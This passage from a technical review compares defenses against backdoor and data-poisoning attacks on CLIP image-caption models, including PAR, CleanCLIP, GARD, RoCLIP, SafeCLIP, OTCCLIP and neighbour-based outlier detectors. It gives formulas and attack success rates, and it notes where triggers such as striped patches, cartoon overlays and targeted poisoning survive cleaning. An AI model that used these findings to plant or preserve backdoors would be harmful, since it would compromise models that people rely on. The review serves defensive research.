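PAR, short for Perturb and Recover, deliberately moves the model away from its poisoned state. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and compares the embeddings of clean images in the two versions. If $u_j^P$ is the embedding of image j in the frozen copy, the average squared distance over a batch is

$$S_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_j - u_j^P\rVert^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(u_j, u_j^P)$$

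$S_{\text{txt}}$ is the same quantity for captions. The loss subtracts both distances from the contrastive loss, but each counts only while it is no greater than a threshold κ:

$$L_{\text{PAR}} = L - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[S_{\text{img}} \le \kappa]\, S_{\text{img}} + \mathbf{1}[S_{\text{txt}} \le \kappa]\, S_{\text{txt}}\right)$$

At first, training lowers the loss mainly by pushing the embeddings away from their old positions. Once both distances exceed κ, only the contrastive loss remains, and it restores the match between images and captions. If the embeddings move back within κ of their old positions, the distance terms apply again.

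Singh and colleagues set κ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of −0.075, so the typical embedding ends up slightly more than 90 degrees from where it began. The classifier can still work after this change because it depends only on the angles between images and class descriptions. If training rotated all the image and text embeddings in the same way, every prediction would stay the same.

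A perfect rotation would also preserve the backdoor, so distance alone can't guarantee its removal. PAR may work because the clean pairs determine where ordinary images and captions go, but not where images with the trigger go. Those images could end up away from the new position of "a photo of a banana". Singh and colleagues support the method with experiments but don't prove that it must work.

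In all twelve cases in the table above, PAR left a lower attack success rate than CleanCLIP at similar accuracy. The comparison is reasonably fair, because κ was chosen to match CleanCLIP's accuracy on the ResNet-50 with the striped patch and then kept for the other triggers and for the vision transformer. But after PAR, the striped patch still worked on 42.4% and 50.1% of images, and the result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three cleaning runs on the ResNet-50. PAR's advantage also depended on the target class. With "strawberry" instead of "banana", the success rate was 28.8% after PAR and 72.9% after CleanCLIP, but with "refrigerator" it was 34.4% and 37.7%.

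PAR's advantage comes partly from its learning-rate schedule, which starts at a higher rate than CleanCLIP's. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR on the ResNet-50 with CleanCLIP's schedule instead of its own, the attack success rate rose from 42.4% to 51.5% for the striped patch and from 0.1% to 25.4% for the striped overlay. The new loss accounts for about half of PAR's improvement over CleanCLIP for the patch and a little more than half for the overlay.

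PAR also uses augmentations, though milder ones than CleanCLIP. It adds random noise to some images and blanks out 0.5 to 1% of the area of others, which is enough to cover a 16 × 16 patch (0.5%). The striped overlay's success rate was 18.7% without the noise and 0.1% with it. The noise is much stronger than the stripes, so it may have masked them. Singh and colleagues say PAR has no bias towards particular triggers, but supporting that claim would require a run without augmentations, and they don't report one.

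A backdoor can also still work in search when it rarely works in classification. After PAR, the triangles worked on only 15.9% of ImageNet images with the vision transformer. When the same model ranked captions for COCO images with the triangles, the attacker's caption was among the top five for 91.5% of them. After CleanCLIP, that figure was 98.5%.

Further tests showed how PAR's results vary with the model and the data:

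- On a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14, PAR reduced the striped patch to 0.0%, while CleanCLIP left 84.5%. PAR's accuracy was about three points lower, at 65.8%, so the comparison was not at equal accuracy.
- Artificially generated images with captions removed more of the backdoor than real pairs did. On ViT-B/32, 250,000 generated pairs left the striped patch at 15.9%, against 50.1% for the same number of real pairs, but accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%.
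- With only 50,000 real pairs, the striped patch on the ResNet-50 kept a success rate of 76.8%.
- On a ResNet-50 that had no backdoor, PAR lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%.

Users rarely know whether a model is poisoned. If they cleaned every downloaded model as a precaution, they would lose about five points of accuracy on the unpoisoned ones too.

Nearly all this evidence concerns backdoors planted by poisoning fine-tuning data. Singh and colleagues cleaned one model that they had pretrained on a million pairs, about 500 of them poisoned, and the success rate of its overlay trigger fell from 91.3% to 0.0%. The model's accuracy was only 5.9% before cleaning, so the result is little evidence about models that people would use.

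### Some pretrained models are harder to clean

Bansal and colleagues pretrained their models with the contrastive loss alone. Some variants of CLIP, such as SLIP, add a unimodal loss in pretraining because it improves accuracy. Verma and colleagues tested whether CleanCLIP also works on models pretrained this way.

They pretrained ResNet-50 models on CC3M and on 6 million pairs from CC12M, once with the contrastive loss alone and once with both losses. The poison rate was 0.05%, with the standard random patch and "banana" as the target. All four backdoors worked on more than 99% of images. Verma and colleagues then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs at a dozen or more learning rates, and measured accuracy and success rate after every epoch. They counted a model as clean if the success rate was 5% or less, and reported the most accurate clean model:

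| Pretraining pairs | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before | Best accuracy at an ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Contrastive | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| 3 million | Contrastive and unimodal | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million | Contrastive | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million | Contrastive and unimodal | 23.86% | 13.05% |

Cleaning did not lower the accuracy of the 6-million-pair model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, but the model pretrained with both the contrastive and unimodal losses lost 45% of its accuracy. Using both losses also led to worse results in three other experiments, all based on the 6 million pairs. Models with vision transformers lost 30% of their accuracy after pretraining with the contrastive loss alone and 41% after pretraining with both. When Verma and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's model through fine-tuning, it lost 17% of its accuracy if they used the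 contrastive loss alone and 33% if they used both. With a label-consistent attack, cleaning raised accuracy by 10% for the contrastive loss alone and lowered it by 16% for both.

The 17% loss on OpenAI's model would leave an accuracy of about 50%. Bansal and colleagues kept 57% on a similar model, but the backdoor still succeeded 17% of the time. Reducing the success rate to 5% may therefore lower accuracy by several more points than their result suggests.

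One possible explanation is that unimodal pretraining on the poisoned data also includes altered copies of the images with triggers. The encoder could learn to recognize the trigger despite the alterations, so similar alterations would do little during cleaning. Verma and colleagues tested a related idea, that cleaning fails because it repeats the pretraining losses. They added a third loss, which trained the image encoder to predict which cluster an image belonged to, and still could not remove the backdoor. They kept the first two losses, however, so the experiment doesn't rule out the idea. Heavy regularization, adding noise to the model's weights, doubling the clean data, training for up to 100 epochs and putting more weight on the unimodal loss also failed.

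The two groups of models differed in batch size as well as loss. Models trained with the contrastive loss alone used a batch size of 256, while those trained with both losses used 128, which may affect how strongly a model learns a backdoor. Verma and colleagues also chose checkpoints of similar accuracy, although training with both losses could have reached higher accuracy. The results come from one pretrained model per condition, but they are consistent across encoders and triggers, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

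Verma and colleagues' results also conflict with the original CleanCLIP paper. When Bansal and colleagues pretrained on poisoned data with both losses, the label-consistent attack succeeded on only 0.01% of images. In Verma and colleagues' version, which used the 6 million pairs, it succeeded on 88.01%. The difference in data seems too small to explain such a large gap.

### When to stop, and how clean is clean?

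Verma and colleagues chose the best model by measuring the backdoor's success rate at every epoch, which a real defender can't do without the trigger. In the three runs they plotted for models with contrastive pretraining, accuracy remained high and the success rate stayed low as training went on, so a defender could simply keep the final model. After pretraining with both losses, the best model appeared partway through, and further training could both reduce accuracy and bring the backdoor back.

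CleanCLIP also assumes that the 100,000 pairs contain no poison. Verma and colleagues left five poisoned pairs in the cleaning set, a rate of 0.005%, or a tenth of the rate in pretraining. After this cleaning, the models with contrastive pretraining that kept their accuracy had attack success rates of 30 to 50%. With both losses in pretraining, the 6-million-pair model reached a 5% attack success rate only after losing about 80% of its accuracy, and every version of the CC3M model stayed at 90% or above. The five pairs appear 100 times in total over 20 epochs, and the model can relearn the backdoor each time.

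PAR worked better in a similar test. Singh and colleagues left 50 images with the striped overlay among their 250,000 cleaning pairs, a rate of 0.02%, and the attack's success rate still fell from 95.6% to 10.7%. With fully clean data, it fell to 0.1%. The trigger, model and cleaning method all differ between the two experiments, so it is unclear which difference made PAR less sensitive to the leftover pairs.

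### Newer approaches

CleanerCLIP, which Xun, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also fine-tunes on augmented data but uses counterfactual examples, whose meaning has been changed in a specific way. Singh and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its code was not available, so their results don't show whether it handles structured triggers any better than CleanCLIP.

In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) adjust the prompts for each class instead of fine-tuning the whole model. They argue that full fine-tuning gives only marginal protection against the strongest attacks and often lowers accuracy, especially when clean data are scarce. However, the adjusted prompts protect only people who use them. If the image encoder is unchanged, a linear probe or a zero-shot classifier with other class descriptions is as vulnerable as before.

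*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) searches for changes to an image that have a large effect on its embedding, then trains the model to ignore them. It started from an experiment on two poisoned vision transformers, one with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image (BadVision) and one with a backdoor triggered by an optimized patch (BadCLIP). Wang, Cai and colleagues searched for the changes that would move the embeddings of 256 clean images furthest, without using the trigger or the target class.

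For BadVision, a faint change to the whole image raised the probability of the target class by 30.61 percentage points, while a patch raised it by 0.03. For BadCLIP, the patch raised it by 3.43 points and the faint change by 0.11. In both cases, the more effective change raised the probability of the target class more than that of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes. The search used a 32 × 32 pixel patch in the centre of the image, while the real trigger was 16 × 16 in a corner, so the defender does not need to know the trigger's size or position.

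GARD uses both kinds of change throughout training. For every clean image x, it finds a faint overall change and a patch that each reduce the cosine similarity to the original embedding as much as possible. If $x^g$ and $x^p$ are the two altered images, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GARD}} = \lambda_{\text{cm}} L + \lambda_g\left[1 - \cos(u(x^g), u(x))\right] + \lambda_p\left[1 - \cos(u(x^p), u(x))\right]$$

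with the last two terms averaged over the batch. Training treats u(x) in these terms as fixed, so it has to move the altered images back to the original instead of moving the original towards them. Like CleanCLIP, this pulls altered images towards their originals, but GARD computes the alterations from the model's current weaknesses instead of taking them from a fixed list.

Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on both ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50: a patch, an overlay, periodic stripes, BadEncoder, BadCLIP and BadVision. GARD reduced the success rate to below 1% in all 12 cases, and no other method they tested, including CleanCLIP and PAR, did so. This is the strongest result so far for removal by fine-tuning, but the six attacks did not include the striped patches, triangles or text overlays that were difficult to remove with CleanCLIP and PAR.

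The cleaning data also differed, with GARD using 20,000 ImageNet samples and CleanCLIP and PAR using 500,000 pairs from CC3M. Because the test images also came from ImageNet, this could have helped GARD keep its accuracy. It could also have helped remove the backdoor, since Bansal and colleagues cut the attack success rate to 0% by fine-tuning on just 5,000 labelled ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues partly address this by testing without parts of the loss. The patch term was critical for removing BadCLIP and the overall term for removing BadVision, so ImageNet data alone can't explain those two results. Running PAR on the same 20,000 samples, and GARD on the striped patch, would make the comparison much more informative.

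## Can a model be pretrained safely on poisoned data?

The training methods RoCLIP and SafeCLIP prevent patch backdoors almost completely, even in an independent test. Results for other attacks conflict. In the designers' tests on CC3M, blended overlays and targeted poisoning nearly always failed. In the independent test, the overlay still worked on more than half of the images, and targeted poisoning succeeded against both methods.

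RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are meant for training a model from scratch on web data without knowing which pairs are poisoned. Unlike CleanCLIP and PAR, they need no clean pairs.

### How RoCLIP works

Yang and colleagues (2023) built RoCLIP to exploit the way poisoned pairs initially lag behind clean ones. Early in training, a photograph of a car is still closer to captions about cars than to an attacker's banana captions. If training pairs the photograph with the nearest caption, that caption will probably be about cars.

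The method keeps a pool of caption embeddings, equal to 2% of the dataset in the main experiments. Every K epochs there is a matching epoch, which handles each batch as follows:

1. Alter the images by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring, and alter the captions by swapping, deleting or replacing words.
2. For each image, find the caption in the pool with the most similar embedding.
3. Compute the contrastive loss with that caption in place of the image's own.
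4. Add the batch's captions to the pool and drop the oldest ones.

If Q is the pool, image j is paired with

$$q_j = \arg\max_{q \in Q} \cos(u_j, q)$$

and $q_j$ replaces $v_j$ in the contrastive loss. In all other epochs, each image keeps its own caption, though the augmentations still apply. Matching in every epoch would harm accuracy, because the nearest caption is often a poor description while the model is still learning.

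Take a photograph of a dog with a correct caption, and the photograph of a parked car with the banana caption. Suppose the pool has only three captions, with these similarities:

| | "a puppy in the sand" | "cars outside a shop" | "bananas at a market" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (own caption: "a dog on a beach") | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Parked car (own caption: "a ripe banana") | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A matching epoch pairs the dog image with the puppy caption, which teaches the model much the same thing as the image's own caption would. It pairs the car image with the caption about cars, so the training step moves the image towards cars instead of bananas.

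With K = 3, two ordinary epochs follow, and both move the car image closer to "a ripe banana" again. If they raise its similarity to "bananas at a market" above 0.3, the next matching epoch will pair the image with that caption, which helps the attacker. A lower K leaves fewer ordinary epochs in which this can happen.

Yang and colleagues trained on a million pairs from CC3M for 24 epochs with K = 3. Targeted poisoning, with 50 captions for each of 16 images, succeeded on 12.5% of the images instead of 93.75%. The success rate of a patch backdoor planted with 150 pairs dropped from 78% to 0%. Each epoch took about 6% longer than in ordinary training.

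Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% with ordinary CLIP to 6.6% with RoCLIP, a loss of nearly a third, although the paper calls RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy "on par" with ordinary CLIP's. Linear-probe accuracy was higher with RoCLIP on nine of ten datasets.

### What the pool adds to the augmentations

Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on 100,000 pairs to separate the effects of the pool from those of the augmentations. They used 90 pairs with a patch and 15 pairs (apparently per target image) for targeted poisoning.

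| Training | Targeted poisoning ASR | Patch ASR | CIFAR-10 linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Augmentations only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Either change alone stopped the patch from working. The augmentations may work because the patch was always in the top left corner, and random cropping moves it, resizes it or cuts it off. Carlini and Terzis had found that a patch in varying positions has almost no effect on the embeddings when few pairs are poisoned.

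The augmentations also raised accuracy, while the pool lowered it. The reason to add the pool is therefore to defend against targeted poisoning, where it cut the remaining attack success rate from 12.5% to 0%. That difference is only one image out of eight or two out of 16, but the pool alone also cut the success rate from 75% to 0%.

Increasing the pool from 0.2% to 20% of the dataset did not change the attacks' success rates, and larger pools gave somewhat better accuracy. RoCLIP also reduced the success rates of blended-overlay, warping and label-consistent attacks to below 1%, but Yang and colleagues did not test the augmentations alone against these attacks.

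An earlier form of RoCLIP gives further evidence that the pool matters mainly for targeted poisoning. The first version of the SafeCLIP paper (Yang et al., October 2023) describes a pool search that starts from the image's own caption instead of the image. With 100 poisoned captions per target, targeted poisoning still succeeded on 15 of 16 images, but a patch on 200 images worked only 0.33% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the targeted attack's success to the number of poisoned pairs, because the nearest neighbour of a poisoned caption is then often another poisoned caption. But a clean banana caption would link the image to the attacker's label just as well. The current rule avoids this problem by searching from the image.

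### Thousands of captions for one image

In a harder test, Yang and colleagues (2023) used up to 10,000 poisoned captions per target and lowered K to 2. Targeted poisoning succeeded on 0% of the images with up to 5,000 captions and on 12.5% with 10,000.

The paper lists 10,000 captions as a poison rate of 1%, which seems to count only one target's captions among the million pairs. If each of the 16 targets had 10,000 captions, the true rate was 16%. The main experiment's stated rate of 0.005% is likewise 0.08% when counting all 800 poisoned pairs.

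The lower K reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, zero-shot accuracy was 21.3% with K = 2, 30.1% with K = 3, and 34.9% for ordinary CLIP.

### Why CleanCLIP's loss fails during pretraining

A defender can use CleanCLIP's combined loss in pretraining. When Yang and colleagues (2023) tried this on 100,000 pairs, the success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 75% to 25%, but the backdoor patch worked on 49% of images with or without the unimodal loss.

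Fine-tuning on clean pairs does nothing to restore the link between trigger and target class, whereas pretraining on poisoned data strengthens that link in every epoch because the contrastive loss includes the poisoned pairs. Yang and colleagues add that the unimodal loss groups triggered images together and the attacker's captions together, which could make the two groups easier to connect.

They also write that CleanCLIP's loss can make a backdoor stronger. In their test on a million pairs, it raised the patch's success rate from 54.3% to 66.7% with 200 poisoned pairs but lowered it from 100% to 63.3% with 500. The final version of the paper, by Yang and colleagues (2024), cites the RoCLIP experiments as confirming the increase, but the backdoor's success rate did not change in those experiments. The evidence shows that the loss is an unreliable pretraining defense, but not that it generally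 helps the attacker. Verma and colleagues' backdoors also survived pretraining with both losses.

### How SafeCLIP works

SafeCLIP tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the contrastive loss altogether. Yang and colleagues (2024) divide training into four stages:

1. **Unimodal warm-up.** For five epochs, the model learns from images and captions separately. A photograph of a car moves towards other cars, and a banana caption towards other banana captions, so the two halves of a poisoned pair move apart.
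2. **One slow epoch with the contrastive loss.** The learning rate is a hundredth of the usual one. This is enough to bring large groups of similar images and captions together, but should be too little for the model to learn rare mismatched pairs.
3. **Sorting.** Pairs whose image and caption are very similar go into a safe set, and all others are treated as risky.
4. **Mixed training.** The contrastive loss uses only the safe pairs, with augmentations. The risky images and captions continue to train separately. After every epoch, the method ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

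Poisoned images that are identical or share a patch could cluster tightly together instead of joining other images of the same kind. SafeCLIP therefore modifies the unimodal loss by replacing each image with its nearest neighbour from a pool of other images, and does the same for captions.

For the sorting, SafeCLIP fits a Gaussian mixture to the similarities, which means that it describes their distribution as the sum of two bell curves. Let the curves have weights $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, means $\mu_1 < \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The probability that a pair with similarity $s_i$ belongs to the higher curve is

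$$p_i = \frac{\pi_2\, \mathcal{N}(s_i; \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)}{\pi_1\, \mathcal{N}(s_i; \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\, \mathcal{N}(s_i; \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)}$$

and the pair is safe if $p_i$ exceeds 0.9. With equal weights, means of 0.1 and 0.3, and standard deviations of 0.05, for example, a pair would need a similarity above about 0.23.

The rule leaves out most clean pairs at first. The safe set began with 11.4% of the pairs in a million-pair dataset and 17.8% in CC3M. If it grows by one percentage point per epoch, it reaches roughly 60% of CC3M by the end of a 48-epoch run.

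### SafeCLIP's results

Yang and colleagues (2024) tested SafeCLIP on CC3M and on a million-pair sample of it. They used a patch at a poison rate of 0.05%, and a blended overlay, warping and a label-consistent attack at 0.15%. They also used targeted poisoning against 16 images at a stated rate of 0.05%, apparently per target, which would be 500 captions per image in the smaller dataset. SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of every attack to 0%, except for the overlay on CC3M, which worked on 0.3% of images. It also stopped the patch and targeted poisoning in a model with a vision transformer.

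The threshold determines how much data the model can use and how much poison gets through. These are the results on a million pairs, with the paper's percentages converted into pairs:

| Threshold for $p_i$ | Data in the safe set | Poisoned pairs left per target, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.4% | 3.75 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 63 |

Even at 0.5, the safe set contained far fewer poisoned pairs than the 226 that a random selection of the same size would include.

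The slow contrastive epoch is essential. Without it, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set, about what random selection would give. One slow epoch lowered this to 0.09%, and a second raised it to 6.8%, presumably because the model had begun to learn the poisoned pairs. (The threshold test implies 0.75% instead of 0.09% for the default settings, so the paper may not calculate the share in the same way both times.)

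Other parts of the method have weaker support. Leaving out the unimodal loss on risky pairs raised the success rate of targeted poisoning from 0% to 12.5%, and leaving out the nearest neighbours raised it to between 12.5% and 25%, or two to four of 16 images. Growing the safe set faster had a larger effect, raising the success rate by 37.5 percentage points when Yang and colleagues, in the first version of the paper, enlarged the set by five percentage points per epoch instead of one.

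SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the computation of a 32-epoch run, mostly for the warm-up. With one unimodal epoch instead of five, it adds 17%.

Yang and colleagues could not separate most of the poisoned pairs after warm-up when the poison rate was as high as 0.5%. They suggest that a small set of clean pairs would help, but needing them would remove one of the method's advantages over fine-tuning.

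### How much accuracy does RoCLIP cost?

In the same experiments by Yang and colleagues (2024), RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of every attack on CC3M and the million-pair sample to 0%, so their main argument for SafeCLIP is accuracy. After training on CC3M, RoCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy by an average of 9.7 points across ten test datasets, while SafeCLIP raised it by 0.9. RoCLIP lowered linear-probe accuracy by 8.3 points, and SafeCLIP raised it by 0.5.

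The RoCLIP paper reports a much smaller loss in zero-shot accuracy. RoCLIP averaged 9.3% on the same ten datasets, about one point below ordinary CLIP, and its linear probes were about six points better.

Two settings changed between the papers. The later comparison used K = 2 instead of 3, and it trained RoCLIP for 24 epochs but ordinary CLIP and SafeCLIP for 48. The researchers stopped RoCLIP early because its attack success rates rise with longer training. If that rise is unavoidable, the shorter training is a drawback of the method. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 9.7 points comes from matching captions and how much from halving the training time. Training an undefended model for 24 epochs on the same data would separate the two effects.

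In the outside test, Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 4.2 points on ImageNet, from 17.0% to 12.8%. SafeCLIP reached 17.2%.

### An outside test

Huang and colleagues ran both methods on their poisoned copies of CC3M as comparisons for their main interest, filtering out poisoned pairs and retraining. They also measured how well SafeCLIP's sorting separates poisoned from clean pairs. The last column gives the probability that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

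| Attack | Poison rate | Undefended ASR | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | SafeCLIP's sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 83% |
| Label-consistent | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 47% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 46% |
| Warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 86% |
| Blended overlay | 0.1% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 57% |
| Targeted | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

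The last column suggests that SafeCLIP fails against backdoors that its sorting can hardly distinguish from clean data. It did worst against the three such triggers, which were the label-consistent attack, the photo filter and the overlay. If the initial safe set contains many poisoned pairs, the later stages train on the backdoor with the contrastive loss from the start.

Targeted poisoning doesn't fit this explanation, since the sorting worked fairly well. However, Huang and colleagues describe attacking one randomly selected image, so each 100% success rate comes from a single attempt. On its own, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. An unusually easy target could explain why both methods failed.

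### What could explain the difference?

| | RoCLIP paper | SafeCLIP paper | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1 million, or 100,000 for the overlay | 1 million and 3 million | 2.3 million |
| Epochs | 24, or 30 with 100,000 pairs | 48, or 24 for RoCLIP | 30 |
| Patch rate | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Overlay rate | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Target class | Random | Random | Banana |
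| Images in targeted poisoning | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues used less poison than the SafeCLIP paper for both the patch and the overlay, so a higher poison rate is not the explanation. Their targeted attack used about 230 captions, fewer than half of the 500 per target that SafeCLIP had resisted.

For the overlay, the choice of picture is a likely cause. Yang and colleagues (2023) took their overlay from Bansal and colleagues, who used random noise, while Huang and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon. Both defenses blur and crop images. Blurring averages out noise that differs from pixel to pixel, but it leaves the outline of a large cartoon recognizable. Repeating Huang and colleagues' experiment with only the overlay changed to noise would test this.

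The target class could matter too, particularly for RoCLIP. About one in 2,000 CC3M captions contains "banana", so a pool with 2% of Huang and colleagues' data would have about 23 clean banana captions, plus any from the attacker. It might have no clean captions for a rare dog breed. An image that has begun to move towards the target class is more likely to have a matching caption in the pool if the class is common. The random classes that RoCLIP's designers used may therefore have made its task easier.

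Training also differed. According to their general settings, Huang and colleagues trained for six more epochs than RoCLIP's designers recommend and used twice the SafeCLIP paper's learning rate. Either difference could let the model learn poisoned pairs faster than the defense corrects them. They list SafeCLIP's warm-up settings but not RoCLIP's K, so readers can't tell whether they used the stronger version of RoCLIP.

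A second group's results are less severe. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compared RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on a million pairs from CC3M. Targeted poisoning succeeded on nine of 16 images with RoCLIP and one with SafeCLIP. The overlay worked on 23.7% of images with RoCLIP and 5.5% with SafeCLIP, and the patch worked on 11.7% and 0%, respectively.

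RoCLIP therefore did worse in both outside tests than in its designers' own tests, while the evidence against SafeCLIP comes mainly from Huang and colleagues. However, Zhang and colleagues' attack settings are uncertain. They give the targeted poisoning rate as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. Some of their attack success rates on undefended models, such as 71.0% for the label-consistent attack, are identical to those in the SafeCLIP paper, even though their stated poison rate is more than three times as high.

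### RoCLIP on a finished model

To compare RoCLIP with PAR, Singh and colleagues tested RoCLIP under conditions its designers did not intend. They trained their poisoned ResNet-50 models for 24 more epochs with RoCLIP on data that still contained the poisoned pairs.

The random patch still worked on 75.1% of images and the striped patch on 82.0%. The success rate fell to 1.5% for the noise overlay and 7.0% for the striped overlay, both lower than with CleanCLIP. Accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to between 47% and 48%.

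These failures are weak evidence about how well the defenses work during pretraining. RoCLIP depends on the poisoned image still being closer to captions that describe it. In a finished model with a backdoor, the triggered image is already close to banana captions, so searching the pool could return the caption the attacker wants. SafeCLIP has the same difficulty, and Singh and colleagues could not adapt it without a large loss of accuracy. On a model with the striped overlay, it reached only 39% accuracy and left an attack success rate of 41%.

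### Matching parts of an image with words

Zhang and colleagues also propose a successor to RoCLIP, called OTCCLIP. It keeps the caption pool but compares individual regions of the image with individual words, because a single embedding can hide a mismatch in the details. If $s_{ab}$ is the similarity of region a and word b, the match between an image and a caption is

$$M = \max_{T} \sum_{a,b} T_{ab}\, s_{ab}$$

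where $T_{ab}$ is the share of region a that the method assigns to word b. The shares are never negative, and their totals for each region and each word are fixed, so one very good match can't account for the whole score. (This leaves out a term that makes the calculation faster.)

Suppose an image has two regions, a car and a tree, and the caption contains the words "car" and "tree". If the similarity is 0.8 for the car and its word, 0.6 for the tree and its word, and close to zero for the mismatched pairs, the best assignment gives half the weight to each correct match, for a score of 0.7. A caption about bananas at a market would score much lower because neither region matches its words well.

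After 32 epochs on the million CC3M pairs, the success rate was 0% for targeted poisoning and for the patch, warping and label-consistent attacks, and 0.3% for the overlay attack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the region-by-region matching with ordinary similarity, targeted poisoning succeeded on 12.5% of the images, which is two images if they used 16 targets. Most of the protection therefore remained without region-by-region matching.

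OTCCLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary CLIP. The figures for ordinary CLIP, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP match those in the earlier papers, so the models probably did not receive equal training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their matching needs more computation than RoCLIP's, which could limit its use on large datasets, but they don't report how much more.

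## Can poisoned pairs be found and removed from the dataset?

A defender can mostly find and remove poisoned pairs that use the standard triggers, but this requires training a model twice and discarding many clean pairs too. Huang and colleagues trained models on poisoned copies of CC3M, removed the 10% of pairs whose images had the most unusual embeddings, and trained again on the rest. The success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. Filters that only check whether a caption fits its image need less compute and also catch simple attacks, but they miss some of the newer ones.

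### Detectors built for labelled data

Many detectors for ordinary classifiers sort the training images by label and look for an odd group within one class. Image-caption datasets have no class labels, so Huang and colleagues tested two supervised methods that don't need them.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the examples with the lowest training loss, because a supervised network learns a trigger faster than it learns real objects. In CLIP, an image's loss also depends on the other captions in the batch, which makes loss a noisy signal of poisoning. CLIP can also learn poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones early in training, the opposite of what ABL assumes. When the trigger was a patch, ABL did worse than random guessing.

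Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. In a supervised classifier, this part is unusually small for poisoned images because the trigger alone determines the output. In CLIP it was unusually large, so Huang and colleagues reversed the rule and treated large parts as suspicious. The reversed rule worked on most triggers with a ResNet-50 but not on the label-consistent attack. With a vision transformer, it scored patched images as much less suspicious than clean ones, so the original rule would have worked better there. A defender who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned can't tell which rule to use.

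### Distance to the neighbours

Huang and colleagues had more success with general methods for finding outliers. A poisoned model places images with the trigger in a cluster far from ordinary images. In a small random sample of the data, a triggered image is usually the only one with the trigger, so its nearest neighbours are clean images that are far away.

Let $N_k(q)$ be the k points nearest to an embedding q, and let $d_k(q)$, the k-distance, be the distance from q to the k-th of them. The k-distance can serve as a suspicion score by itself. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares it with the k-distances of the neighbours:

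$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A value near 1 means that q lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. Here are three invented images with k = 2:

| Image | Its 2-distance | 2-distances of its two neighbours | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.125 |
| Rare deep-sea fish | 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Street with a trigger patch | 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 2.25 |

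Unlike the k-distance, SLOF can separate the fish from the patched street, because the fish's neighbours are isolated too. A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to a power that depends on the local geometry of the data, and gave nearly the same results as SLOF.

Huang and colleagues scored each image against a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using both image and caption embeddings as possible neighbours, with k = 16. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has only about an 18% chance of sharing its batch with another. They used batches to save time, but the sampling probably also helps detection. Their copy of CC3M contained about 230 poisoned images at this rate, so a search of the whole dataset could have found 16 close neighbours for each of them. The number of poisoned images in a batch depends on the poison rate, not on the total number in the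 dataset, so a batch from 400 million pairs would work just as well at the same rate.

### How well the scores separate poison from clean data

The AUC (area under the ROC curve), the measure given earlier for SafeCLIP's sorting, is how often a poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a clean one.

| Attack | ABL, ResNet-50 | Cognitive Distillation, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ViT-B/16 | k-distance, ViT-B/16 |
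|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.86% | 97.17% | 99.86% | 96.42% | 98.48% |
| Label-consistent | 63.50% | 48.68% | 97.10% | 71.48% | 69.22% |
| Photo filter | 61.69% | 98.33% | 99.61% | 97.71% | 99.06% |
| Warping | 56.07% | 99.19% | 99.85% | 96.59% | 98.45% |
| Blended overlay | 60.07% | 99.64% | 99.88% | 88.43% | 99.68% |
| Targeted | 55.37% | 99.99% | 99.96% | 98.51% | 95.71% |

(The poison rate was 0.01% for targeted poisoning and for the patch on the ResNet-50, 0.07% for the label-consistent attack, and 0.1% for the rest.)

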